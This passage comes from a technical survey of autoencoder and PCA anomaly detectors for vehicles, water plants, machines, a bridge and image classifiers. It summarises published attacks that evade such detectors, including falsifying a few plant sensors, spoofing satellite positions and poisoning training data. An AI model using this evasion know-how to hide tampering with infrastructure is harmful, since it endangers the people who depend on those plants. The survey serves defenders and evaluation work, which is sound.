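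Such idealised attacks can make a detector look worse than it would be in practice. A simulated spoofer places every point exactly where intended, while a real one misses some, and the misses are themselves anomalies. Combining sensors to locate a car is not a complete defence. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that can push such a car off the road by spoofing the satellite position at moments when it outweighs the other sensors.

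Another weakness of edited recordings is that the car does not react to the false position. When Mohammadi and colleagues shift a recorded position sideways, the satellite track leaves the lane, while the speed and direction readings still match a car that stays in it. In a live attack, the car would steer to correct the false error, so the satellite track would stay in the lane while the direction sensor showed the car turning out of it. A cross-check between the sensors finds the same disagreement in both cases, but an autoencoder that has mainly learned what a normal satellite track looks like could detect the edited attack and miss the live one.

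## Long recordings from plants, machines and structures

Fixed installations suit reconstruction-error detection better than vehicles do. A water-treatment plant repeats nearly the same cycle every day, and dozens of sensors measure parts of one physical process, so a false reading usually contradicts several true ones. Researchers can also attack a working plant and let its controllers respond, whereas the controllers cannot respond to changes made in a road recording afterward.

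When a pump removes one litre a second more than flows into a tank with a floor area of 2 m², the level falls by 30 mm a minute. If an attacker freezes the level sensor at its current reading of 700 mm, the reading is 600 mm too high after 20 minutes. A level of 700 mm with the pump running may be normal at a single moment, so an autoencoder that receives one reading at a time could miss the attack. A window of several minutes shows the pump running while the level stays still, which never happens in normal operation.

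### Three water datasets

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) comes from a small but fully working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. WADI (Water Distribution) comes from a distribution network at the same university. BATADAL is a simulated network named after a competition, which Taormina, Galelli and colleagues described in *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (2018). The channels in all three include pump and valve states as well as sensor readings.

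| Dataset | Channels | Normal recording | Recording with attacks | Attacks | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 51 | 7 days | 4 days | 36 | 1 second |
| WADI | 123 to 127 | 14 days | 2 days | 16 | 1 second |
| BATADAL | 43 | 365 days | 87 days | 7 | 1 hour |

WADI exists in more than one form, so two papers that report results on it may have used different data. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists 127 sensors, while *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) lists 123 and a normal recording of 784,542 seconds, about nine days.

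The SWaT attackers sent false readings to the plant's controllers or overrode the controllers' commands. One attack, like the tank example, held a level reading at 700 mm and kept the outflow pump running for 20 minutes to empty the tank. The plant then took a long time to return to its usual cycle. The labels mark this recovery as normal, so an alarm during it counts as false even though the plant is still behaving unusually. Some labelled attacks never had their intended effect, but a detector that doesn't flag them still scores lower.

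In BATADAL, the attackers hid their actions from the central control room by replaying readings recorded at the same hour of an earlier day. The simulation has flaws. After one attack that should have made a tank overflow, the data return to the regular cycle at once, although a real tank would need time to drain the excess water.

### Autoencoders and principal component analysis

In *Deep-Learning Approach to the Detection and Localization of Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Taormina and Galelli (2018) trained an autoencoder on normal BATADAL data and reported that it identified every attack. In *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) asked how small and simple such a model could be. They tested autoencoders on all three datasets and compared them with PCA and with a convolutional network that predicts the next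 readings from earlier ones.

Their autoencoder first expands a window of readings into a larger layer, then compresses it to a code half the size of the input. To score a time step, they divide each channel's error by the largest error that channel had in training and take the highest result. They raise an alarm only if this score stays above a threshold for a set time. Taking the highest result instead of the average keeps a large error in one channel from being diluted by the others, a problem that can hide a false car in a lidar scan.

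The table gives F1 scores. According to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis*, attacks make up 12.1% of the test recordings for SWaT and 5.8% for WADI, so a detector that flagged every step would have an F1 of 0.22 on SWaT and 0.11 on WADI.

| Model | SWaT | WADI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on single readings | 0.817 | 0.653 | 0.875 |
| PCA on windows | 0.879 | 0.683 | No gain |
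| Convolutional network | 0.871 | 0.714 | 0.833 |
| Autoencoder | 0.844 | 0.750 | 0.919 |
| Autoencoder on frequencies | 0.873 | Not suitable | 0.937 |

The autoencoder also did better on BATADAL than Taormina and Galelli's, whose F1 Kravchik and Shabtai give as 0.886. But on SWaT, PCA on windows had a slightly higher F1 than any of the neural networks. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that many of the relations in SWaT are linear, and they advise builders to try PCA first. (A second table in their paper gives 0.54 instead of 0.653 for PCA on single WADI readings, so the WADI figures for PCA are less certain.)

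Window length mattered as much as the choice of model. Extending the window to ten steps lowered PCA's F1 on BATADAL from 0.875 to 0.479. Ten steps cover ten hours in BATADAL, during which water demand changes a lot, but less than a minute in SWaT, which was reduced to one reading every five seconds.

In the last row of the table, the autoencoder has a different input. It reconstructs the energy in a signal's two or three strongest frequency bands, computed for each window. This can reveal slow attacks that change a plant's rhythm, but the window has to cover at least one full cycle, so short attacks in quick succession merge into one long alarm. In WADI, only 44 channels had a clear rhythm, with a period of 24 hours, while the attacks lasted about ten minutes.

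On SWaT, the autoencoder had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.80, for an F1 of 0.844. Given the share of attacked time, these figures imply that it flagged about 1.4% of normal steps, or 90 minutes out of 110 hours. An operator could probably tolerate that, particularly if much of the flagged time was recovery after real attacks. WADI is a harder test. Its creators told Kravchik and Shabtai that it has faulty and noisy sensors and that demand changes every hour. They consider it closer to what a detector would face in practice.

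### Sensors that changed between training and testing

Kravchik and Shabtai found that many SWaT channels had different distributions in the training and test recordings. They removed these channels, which would have caused constant false alarms. They identified them by measuring the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, which show the share of readings below each value. The standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test instead uses the largest vertical gap between the curves, which makes it too sensitive to small shifts. If a sensor always reads 0.50 in training and 0.51 in testing, the largest gap is 1, the maximum possible, but the area is only 0.01.

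They removed 12 channels from WADI and only one from BATADAL, whose simulated sensors do not drift. Removing channels seems to have improved detection on WADI a great deal. Their PCA detector had an F1 of 0.653 there, compared with 0.10 for an earlier study's PCA detector, and they credit part of the improvement to removing unstable channels. Replacing PCA with an autoencoder raised F1 by only another 0.10.

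However, Kravchik and Shabtai chose the channels by comparing the training data with the test data, which an operator cannot do before the attacks happen. An attack can also change a channel's distribution, so the procedure may discard useful evidence. For plants without test data, they suggest comparing the first half of the training recording with the second, then checking again during operation. This is realistic, but their scores don't measure how well it works. A week of training data may also be too short to reveal which sensors will drift.

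### Point adjustment

Many studies of long recordings report much higher F1 scores than these, often because of a scoring rule called point adjustment. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) explains that the rule gives every time step in an attack the highest score of any step in that attack, so the whole attack counts as detected if a single step raises an alarm. The usual argument for the rule is that one alarm may be enough to make an operator act.

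Suppose a detector ignores its input and raises an alarm at random on 5% of steps. During an attack of 100 steps, the probability of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Point adjustment therefore credits the attack in full 99.4% of the time, although the detector flags only 5% of its steps on average.

The rule also inflates precision, because it counts all 100 steps as correct alarms while each false alarm still counts as one step. If attacks of this length fill 12.1% of a recording, as attacks do in SWaT, the random detector's precision rises from 0.12 to 0.73 and its F1 from 0.07 to 0.84. That F1 happens to match the 0.844 that Kravchik and Shabtai's autoencoder achieved on SWaT without any adjustment. Longer attacks inflate the scores further. With attacks of 1,200 steps, or 20 minutes at one reading a second, a detector that raises random alarms on 0.5% of steps has an adjusted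 F1 of 0.98.

Kim and colleagues exposed this problem in 2022. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) summarises their result as showing that point adjustment gave random scores a near-perfect F1. Point adjustment also raises the scores of real detectors. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), F1 rises from 0.32 to 0.85 after adjustment, with the same alarms.

Several replacements keep the idea that one timely alarm can be enough:

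- **Unadjusted precision.** *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite F-score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the precision of the individual alarms. The random detector's score falls from 0.84 to about 0.22, the same as for flagging everything.
- **A time limit.** An alarm counts only if it comes within the first k steps of the attack. With k = 10, the random detector catches 40% of attacks instead of 99.4%.
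- **A minimum share.** The rule credits the whole attack only if the detector flags at least K% of it. At K = 20, random alarms on 5% of steps almost never qualify.

Researchers can also correct a score for chance. The corrected score is (V − E)/(1 − E), where V is the detector's score, E is the expected score of a random detector and 1 is the maximum score. In the SWaT example, this correction would reduce an adjusted F1 of 0.90 to 0.36. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the same principle in a newer measure.

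Lyu tested whether random detectors could also score well on the newer measures, using six collections of recordings that did not include the water data. With one attempt, a random detector came within 10% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of recordings, even on affiliation-F1, the weakest measure. That share rose to more than a quarter when Lyu kept the best of three attempts, and to 98% with 41 attempts. Results on measures built on precision and recall hardly changed. The number of attempts matters because researchers often try dozens of settings on the same test recording and report the best.

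*PhaseNet++* (2026), an industrial-system detector tested on SWaT, avoids both problems. It uses no point adjustment and sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on normal validation data. Results obtained this way are likely to look worse than older ones, even if the detector is better.

### Faulty machines

The DCASE challenge (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) tests detectors on faults that nobody is trying to hide. Since 2020, its Task 2 has asked participants to recognise a broken machine from its sound after training only on normal recordings. The organisers' baseline is an autoencoder that receives 640 numbers, the loudness in 128 frequency bands over five short time frames. Its score for a clip is the mean squared reconstruction error.

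The challenge also tests what happens when normal conditions change. For each machine, participants get 990 clips from the original condition and only ten from another, which may differ in speed, load or background noise. One threshold has to work for both conditions. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025) reports the baseline's AUROC separately for each condition, comparing that condition's normal clips with all the machine's faulty clips.

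| Machine | Original condition | Changed condition |
|---|---|---|
| Toy car | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Toy train | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Bearing | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Fan | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Gearbox | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Slide rail | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Valve | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The fan's 0.39 means that a healthy fan in the changed condition scored higher than a faulty clip 61% of the time. Any threshold low enough to catch most faults would also flag most healthy fans after the change. The ten extra clips do little to prevent this, because they make up only 1% of the training data and a large error on them barely affects the average error that training minimises.

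A second version of the baseline measures the reconstruction error as a Mahalanobis distance, once for each condition, and keeps the smaller result. It raised the fan's AUROC in the original condition to 0.78 but left it at 0.39 in the changed one. Ten clips are probably too few to estimate the normal errors well.

*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from two microphones, one near the machine and one further away. The distant one picks up relatively more background noise, so a detector can use it to identify sounds that don't come from the machine. The baseline uses only one channel. Its average AUROC over seven machines was 0.67 in the original condition and 0.53 in the changed one, the same as in 2025 to two decimal places.

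More powerful models don't necessarily solve this. In *Robust Train-Normal Calibration for First-Shot Machine Sound Anomaly Detection*, Zhang and Li (2026) used pretrained audio models for their challenge entry. They conclude that the main problem was a few normal clips with unstable, very high scores and a fragile balance between the two conditions, more than the quality of the models, so they focused on calibrating the scores with normal training clips.

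### An accident on a bridge

Structures such as bridges have even fewer recorded failures than machines. In *Detecting the Unexpected*, Jaiswal, Hellum and Heiberg (2026) had only one accident to work with. They put two sensor units about 70 metres apart under a Norwegian bridge and recorded for 11 days in August 2025, measuring acceleration in three directions and strain in the metal beams. They reduced the resulting eight channels from five readings a second to one a minute.

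They tried an autoencoder that compresses its input to one number, an isolation forest, and the clustering method DBSCAN, which treats points far from any dense group as anomalies. Only DBSCAN produced a clear peak at the time of the accident, 1:15 a.m. on 24 August. The autoencoder and the isolation forest each produced five prominent peaks, all at other times.

The result is weak evidence for DBSCAN and against autoencoders. Jaiswal and colleagues had no independent record of when the accident happened, so they determined the time by inspecting the same sensor data. An event that stands out to a person looking at a graph is also likely to stand out to a method that measures distance from other points. The researchers also tuned each method's settings, apparently without setting aside test data. The autoencoder's five peaks may have been real but unrecorded events, such as unusually heavy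 lorries.

Reducing the data to one value a minute may also have hurt the results. Each minute contains 300 readings, so if the values are averages, a two-second impact shrinks to a thirtieth of its size. An autoencoder applied to the original readings might have performed differently.

### Seasons, wear and maintenance

A detector trained on eleven days in August would probably raise false alarms in January, when the cold beams contract and the strain readings shift. SWaT's seven days of normal data have the same limitation. BATADAL's normal data cover a full year, but a model trained on a full year may accept readings that are normal only in another season. For example, if water enters a plant at 4 °C in winter, the model may accept that reading in July, when it would mean a broken thermometer. Giving the model the date or the outdoor temperature would help it distinguish the two cases.

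Sobonski and Roedig (2024), in *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods*, modelled an autoclave, a heated pressure vessel used in manufacturing. Simple methods detected attacks very well, but fluctuating environmental conditions were a significant challenge even in simulation.

Wear raises the score gradually. Suppose a pump delivers 0.5% less water each month for the same power, and the detector raises an alarm when the flow deviates by more than 3%. From the seventh month, the alarm sounds whenever the pump runs. Maintenance raises the score suddenly, because readings from a new pump or a recalibrated sensor don't match the old training data. This is easier to manage, since the operator knows the date of the change and can collect new normal data from then on.

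A detector can follow slow changes without retraining by comparing each error with the mean and standard deviation of recent errors. Kravchik and Shabtai got better results on SWaT when they computed these from the test data instead of the training data, which is how they discovered the drift. But attacks also inflate these statistics. If normal errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 12% of recent steps belong to an attack with an average error of 5, the overall mean becomes 0.6 and the standard deviation 1.9. The attack is then only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold of three standard deviations would miss most of it.

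Physical rules stay valid longer than learned correlations. For example, water that enters a tank must either raise the level or leave, whatever the season or the pump. *Physics-Augmented Autoencoder-Based Cyber-Attack Detection for Critical Water Infrastructure* proposes adding such constraints, along with the plant's control logic, to an autoencoder. The sensors used to check them still need calibration.

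### The risk in retraining

Retraining removes false alarms caused by drift, but it can also remove true alarms. If the operator retrains the pump detector every month, the deviation never exceeds 0.5%, so nobody gets a warning that the pump is wearing out. An attacker who shifts a flow reading by 0.5% a month would also go unnoticed, and after a year the reading would be 6% wrong. Running the original model beside the new one reduces this risk, because the original model's error still reflects the total change.

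New training data may also contain attacks or faults that nobody noticed. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested this on SWaT with 11 detectors, including two autoencoders. They added attack readings equal to 1% to 10% of the normal training data, choosing them either at random or by how close they were to the average normal reading. In a third test, they instead added small random noise to some of the normal readings.

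The added attack readings worsened detection the most, especially for detectors that score a reading by its distance from its neighbours or by the local density of the data. PCA and the isolation forest were relatively stable, and the autoencoders fell between these two groups. The random noise had little effect, but Ozbek and colleagues tried only one strength.

The way they split the data probably explains part of the damage. For all but one of the detectors, they randomly assigned each second of readings to training or testing. At the 10% level, about half of all the attack seconds ended up in the training data. For a test reading from an attack, there was then a roughly three-in-four chance that the second just before or after it was in the training data, labelled as normal. A nearest-neighbour detector would match the test reading to that almost identical one and accept the attack. An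 old attack in the training data might do much less to hide a new and different one.

Other assumptions make the results optimistic. Ozbek and colleagues set every threshold with clean, labelled validation data. Operators who fail to notice attacks in their training data would probably miss them in their validation data too. The researchers also did not optimise the added readings against a particular detector. They cite earlier work in which carefully designed training data distorted PCA, so PCA may be less stable against a deliberate attacker than it was here.

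A detector's accuracy on clean data did not predict how well it withstood contamination. An operator who chooses the detector with the best F1 on a clean recording may therefore pick one that gets much worse the first time it is retrained on contaminated data.

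## Tests against attackers who know about the detector

An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and chooses inputs to evade it. Few attackers in the tests so far did this. Ozbek and colleagues, for example, did not tailor their false readings to any particular detector. A detection rate against an adaptive attacker means little without a statement of what the attacker knows and can change.

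### Small perturbations

In image tests, researchers often let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Let r be the difference between an image and its reconstruction at one pixel, and e the attacker's change there. If the reconstruction stays the same, the new error is

mean of (r + e)² = mean of r² + 2 · mean of re + mean of e²

The last term is at most (8/255)², or about 0.001. The middle term is zero if the change is uncorrelated with the existing differences. In that case, if an image has an error of 0.01 and the threshold is 0.015, the perturbation raises the error by only about a fifth of the amount needed to reach the threshold, so a detector that uses raw error will often miss it.

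An informed attacker can do better by making the middle term negative. In this example, the term can be as low as −0.006, which would give the perturbed image a lower score than the original. For a linear autoencoder, the zero-error proof shows that an unlimited set of inputs has no reconstruction error.

### MagNet and its re-evaluation

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) added a comparison between the classifier's class probabilities for the original image and for its reconstruction. Rausch and colleagues later made the same comparison with labels. If the autoencoder removes a perturbation that made the classifier mistake a cat for a truck, the pixels barely change but the probabilities change a great deal. If an image passes the detector, MagNet classifies its reconstruction, which may no longer contain perturbations that the detector missed.

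They first tested attackers who knew the classifier but did not account for MagNet. The defence succeeded on an attacked image if the detector rejected it or the classifier labelled it correctly. On handwritten digits, where the detector needed only reconstruction error and not the second comparison, the success rate was above 99% for nine of ten attacks. On CIFAR-10 photographs it ranged from 76% to 100%, but the defence lowered accuracy on normal photographs from 90.6% to 86.8%.

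Meng and Chen also reported that the attack succeeded every time when the attacker knew the autoencoder that rebuilt the images. They therefore trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random, which raised accuracy to about 80%. This is roughly what to expect if the attacker guesses which autoencoder is in use. Accuracy was about 92% when the guess was wrong and about 0% when it was right, and a guess is wrong seven times in eight, which gives an average of 81%. The test left out the detectors, and its attacker prepared for only one autoencoder at a time.

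Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, removed both limitations. Their attacker knew MagNet's design but not its parameters, and had to fool both the detectors and the classifier. The attack succeeded for 99% of digits and 100% of photographs, even though the attacker had to make the classifier give a particular wrong label.

MagNet forced the attacker to make larger changes. The average Euclidean distance from the original image rose from 1.64 to 2.25 for digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 for photographs. But each photograph in this collection has 3,072 values, so a distance of 0.45 corresponds to a mean squared difference of only about 0.00007.

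Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar defence that rebuilds images with a generative adversarial network. The average distance from the original images was 4.3 for the attacked images and 5.8 for their reconstructions. Reconstruction had made the perturbation larger, so a defender can't assume that reconstructing an input moves it closer to normal data.

### Diffusion defences in 2025 and 2026

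Later work mostly uses the reconstruction itself and ignores the reconstruction error. In diffusion purification, a diffusion model cleans the image and a classifier labels the result. Researchers report robust accuracy, which is the share of attacked images that still get the right label, and do not measure how often a detector would raise an alarm. Their results matter for detectors because comparing an input with its reconstruction can reveal a perturbation only if the reconstruction removes or changes it.

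These defences are hard to test. Cleaning takes many steps and gives a different result each time, so an attack that follows only part of the calculation can fail even if the defence is not robust. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned the usual tests for this reason. *ADBM* (2024) also calls the existing tests of DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, insufficient. The original estimate of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%, while *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later estimate of 45.83%.

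*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) compares DiffPure with two newer defences that repeatedly adjust the image until it scores as more normal under the diffusion model. The figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | BPDA test | PGD-EOT test | DiffBreak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81% | 51% | 0% |
| AAOpt | 91% | 85% | 85% |
| TARO-2-AA | 92% | 87% | 90% |

DiffPure's robustness evidently depended on which test the researchers chose. In the BPDA test, the attacker only approximates part of the defence's calculations, while PGD-EOT follows them more closely. DiffBreak removes the limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel and allows smoother changes that still look natural. The DiffPure version in the last column also uses a newer diffusion model.

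The newer figures are high, but Wesego and Rooshenas tested their own method, and used only 64 images for DiffBreak. TARO-2, a version that isn't trained on attacks, had a robust accuracy of 88% under PGD-EOT. This fell to 71% in another test, which used 128 images and followed the whole cleaning process instead of approximating it. TARO-2-AA's accuracy stayed at 88% in that test, but it includes a model trained on examples of attacks, so it loses the advantage of needing only normal data. DiffPure's figures fell under later tests, so independent researchers should try to break these methods before anyone relies on them.

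Such testing takes a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that one successful attack on a diffusion defence took two days on two large graphics processors. It estimates worst-case accuracy at 14.1%, though the defence's randomness also causes mistakes on images that the classifier would otherwise label correctly. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies showing that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models. It still uses AutoAttack, with a more complete calculation of the defence, so that its results can be compared with those of other methods.

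### False readings in water networks

An attacker on a plant network may control only some of the sensors, but doesn't have to keep the changes invisible to a person. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) tested the autoencoder that Taormina and Galelli had built for water networks. In these tests, the attacker manipulates the plant and falsifies readings on their way to the monitoring system so that the plant looks normal.

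The study compared three attackers. The informed attacker knows the detector and its threshold. The uninformed attacker knows only that the plant uses some kind of deep learning, but has recordings of normal operation. The third attacker replays readings from the same hour of an earlier day. The table gives recall on WADI, one of the study's two water datasets. Recall was 0.68 without any false readings.

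| Sensors falsified | Informed attacker | Uninformed attacker | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Those on one controller | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The informed attacker needed to falsify only four sensors to cut recall to 0.12. Erba and colleagues chose these four to favor the attacker, but taking over a single controller, with whichever sensors were connected to it, had the same effect.

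Recall here is the share of attacked time steps that the detector flagged. A recall of 0.12 could therefore still include a useful alarm, given that the detector flagged only about 1% of normal steps. In a live test on the WADI plant, where attackers could change every reading, the detector caught four of five physical manipulations when nobody hid them, but none when an attacker, informed or uninformed, falsified the readings.

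Replay often made attacks easier to detect because the old readings contradicted the true ones. With 30 sensors replayed, recall rose from 0.68 to 0.89. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay raises more alarms unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. Results from BATADAL, the simulated network, fit this fairly well, since replaying 35 of its 43 channels raised recall from 0.60 to 0.69. But replaying only the sensors on one BATADAL controller lowered recall to 0.36, and replaying ten or fewer sensors in WADI also lowered it. A defender therefore can't count on partial replay being easier to detect.

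Keeping the detector secret helped only somewhat. In BATADAL, when the attacker controlled every reading, recall fell to 0.14 for both the informed and the uninformed attacker. Recall was only 0.22 even when the uninformed attacker had just 5% of the normal recordings.

### Trusted sensors

In the four-sensor test, 78 of the 82 WADI sensors still gave true readings, so having many true readings does not guarantee detection. The detector compares the average error over all channels with its threshold, and averaging can hide a contradiction between a few channels. The true readings must also contain enough information to expose the attack.

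Suppose water flows into a tank at 5 litres a second, the outflow meter shows 3, and the level stays constant because 2 litres a second are leaking away. Normally the level rises when inflow exceeds outflow, so these three readings are inconsistent. An attacker who controls the outflow meter can make it show 5, and all three then agree. The inflow and level readings are still true, but they don't reveal the leak because a constant level is normal with an inflow of 5.

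A second outflow meter that the attacker can't reach would still show 3. Together with the true inflow and level, that reading would expose the leak whatever the first meter shows. More generally, if normal data lie in a subspace of d dimensions and the defender can trust m readings, those readings usually provide m − d checks that the attacker can't influence. For the tank, d is 2, so two trusted readings provide no check and three provide one.

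The trusted meter must also be independent. If both outflow meters report through the same controller, an attacker who takes over that controller can falsify both readings. It would make sense to train a separate detector on the trusted readings alone, so that errors in other channels can't dilute or cancel the contradiction.

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, found that consistency between sensors also matters for other kinds of detector. They tested four published plant detectors that don't use deep learning against an attacker who could falsify selected sensors but had no physical model of the plant. Three were vulnerable, and in some cases a constant false reading reduced recall to zero. They attribute the fourth detector's resistance to its checks on properties including agreement between sensors and plausible changes over time. As an analogy, they describe an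 attacker replaying old security-camera footage of a public place, where other sensors can show that the weather or daylight in the footage is wrong.

A reading can also be false without being statistically unusual. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that USAD, an autoencoder-based detector, can struggle with attacks that stay within two standard deviations of normal data. A more sensitive detector would also flag many normal readings, whereas an independent sensor adds information.

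### Contaminated training data

An attacker who can alter the training data may be able to weaken the detector instead of having to hide from it. When Ozbek and colleagues added attack readings equal to 10% of the normal SWaT training data, the autoencoder's F1 fell from 0.87 to about 0.57. A sequence autoencoder's F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.44 with only 1% added. PCA's F1 started lower, at 0.81, but never fell by more than 0.045.

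The sequence autoencoder's result may be too pessimistic. Its test data came from the second half of the attack recording, while the added readings apparently came from the whole recording, so the model had probably learned parts of the test attacks as normal. The autoencoder's gradual decline is still a good reason to control who can edit stored sensor data and to check old recordings before retraining.

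### Authentication, independent channels and several detectors

Authenticated sensors attach a code to each reading that an attacker without the secret key can't forge. This would stop the concealment attacks on WADI if the codes covered the whole path from sensor to detector. Erba and colleagues point out that this would be expensive, because many plants use decades-old devices that support neither authentication nor encryption. Authentication can't show that a measurement is true. A gyroscope disturbed by sound would send a correctly authenticated false reading, and so would a receiver that computes its position from forged satellite signals.

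Independent channels, such as a camera or a second inertial sensor with a different resonance, can help in both cases if the attacker can't reach them all. Checks based on physical invariants are harder to corrupt because they need little training data, but an attacker who controls every reading a check uses can still satisfy it.

Combining several detectors helps less if they are all trained on the same readings. Erba and colleagues applied their uninformed attack to an LSTM detector and a convolutional one on BATADAL. With all 43 channels falsified, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the LSTM detector and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the convolutional one. The attack made the readings look normal without being designed for either model, and both models had learned roughly the same patterns of normal readings. Extra detectors also add false alarms. Three detectors that each flag 1% of normal inputs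 may together flag up to 3%.

Authentication and independent channels therefore seem more useful than another autoencoder, because they limit what the attacker can change. Any added detector should use information that the first one lacks, such as arrival times or readings from a sensor on a separate network.

### What a claim of robustness must show

Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers attack their own defence with full knowledge of it before claiming robustness. If the claim depends on secret parameters, the attacker should at least have a copy of the defence with different parameters. The test must include every part of the system, unlike Meng and Chen's test without detectors. Researchers should also set the threshold on separate normal data and report the false-alarm rate.

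A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust unless the attack was strong enough. *ADBM* ran its attack three times on 512 images and checked that further effort did not increase its success rate. Another useful check is to remove the limit on how much the attacker can change the image. The attacker can then replace it with a normal photograph of something else, so if the attack still fails, the test is flawed.

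A study of attacks on sensors should state which readings the attacker can see, which they can change, and how much normal data they have. It should repeat the test with different numbers of spoofed sensors and with realistic groups, such as all the sensors on one controller.

Recall doesn't measure how much harm an undetected attacker can do. A spoofer who stays just below the two-speed detector's limit of 1 m/s can keep shifting the reported position for as long as the attack lasts. If the car also checks its position against a landmark every kilometre, a car travelling at 20 m/s does so every 50 seconds. The spoofer can then shift the position by at most about 50 metres between checks.

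## Locating the fault: what the error map shows

An error map shows the reconstruction error for each pixel, time step or sensor instead of averaging it into one score. Many people prefer autoencoders because the map gives an operator who gets an alarm a hint about where to look. *Novelty detection in rover-based planetary surface images using autoencoders* (Stefanuk and Skonieczny, 2022) cites an earlier comparison on images from Mars, in which autoencoders detected novelties about as well as other methods, or marginally better, and were easier to visualise.

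By definition, an error map shows where the input differs from its reconstruction. An operator may also want to know what caused the difference and whether it affects the perception model's output. The map gives at best a clue to the cause, and it contains no information about the perception model.

### How one false reading spreads

The two-speed detector rebuilds (20, 26) as (23, 23) because the false satellite speed shifts the shared code, which also changes the reconstruction of the true wheel speed. Engineers call this effect smearing. Both errors are 3, and no method of ranking the two sensors can break the tie, because either lowering the satellite speed to 20 or raising the wheel speed to 26 would make the reading normal.

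A third sensor helps locate the fault. If a radar also measures 20 m/s, the reading is (20, 26, 20), the average is 22, and the errors are 2, 4 and 2. The satellite receiver then has the largest error. But if the spoofer also controls the radar, the reading is (20, 26, 26), the average is 24, and the errors are 4, 2 and 2. The wheel sensor now has the largest error, even though it is the only one that is right.

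The error map can point to a healthy sensor even when only one reading is false. Suppose a motor shaft turns three times as fast as each of two wheels, so a normal reading is (30, 10, 10) turns per second. If the shaft sensor wrongly reads 41, a linear autoencoder with a one-number code returns (39, 13, 13), the closest reading with the right proportions. The reconstruction error is then 2 for the faulty shaft sensor and 3 for each healthy wheel sensor. Scaling the channels to the same range before training would prevent this particular mistake.

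*PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) describes a more general remedy for linear models, called reconstruction-based contribution. For each sensor in turn, the method changes only that sensor's reading to minimize the total squared error, then ranks the sensors by how much the error fell. In the shaft example, the total is 4 + 9 + 9 = 22. Changing the shaft reading removes all of it, while changing one wheel reading removes at most 9.9. Unlike ranking by raw error, this method guarantees that if only one sensor is faulty, no healthy sensor ranks above it, although the two speed sensors still tie.

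Neural networks also smear one sensor's error across the others. Haldimann, Guerriero and colleagues (2019), in *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs*, added constant offsets to readings from eight sensors in a petrochemical plant. Their network predicts each sensor's next reading from the earlier readings of all eight, so one false value can affect every prediction. In one example, a healthy sensor had the largest error until the offset reached about 15% of the faulty sensor's average reading. Adding a training penalty on the covariance between predictions, which discourages the network from mixing sensors, lowered this threshold to about 5%.

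The penalty also made faults harder to detect, probably because small offsets are detected through the relations between sensors. Haldimann and colleagues therefore used one network without the penalty to detect faults and another with it to identify the faulty sensor. With a random offset of 5% to 30% in one sensor at a time, this method identified the right one in 83 of 100 runs. The detector couldn't detect offsets of this size in one of the eight sensors, so the best possible result was about 87.5%.

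### Naming the attacked sensor in a plant

Kravchik and Shabtai reported that the attacked channel was among the few with the largest errors in eight of ten SWaT attacks. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, repeated the test with 156 manipulations of sensors and actuators (parts such as pumps and valves). Of these, 43 came from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. Their neural networks predict the plant's next state instead of reconstructing the current one, but the error for each channel has the same form. The table shows where the attacked channel ranked when the detector first raised an alarm. A GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a simpler relative of the LSTM.

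| Network | Ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM | 24% | 55% | 66% |

This is far better than guessing, since a random choice among SWaT's 51 channels would be right 2% of the time. But the channel with the largest error was usually not the attacked one, and an operator who checked the top ten would still miss the attacked channel about three times in ten.

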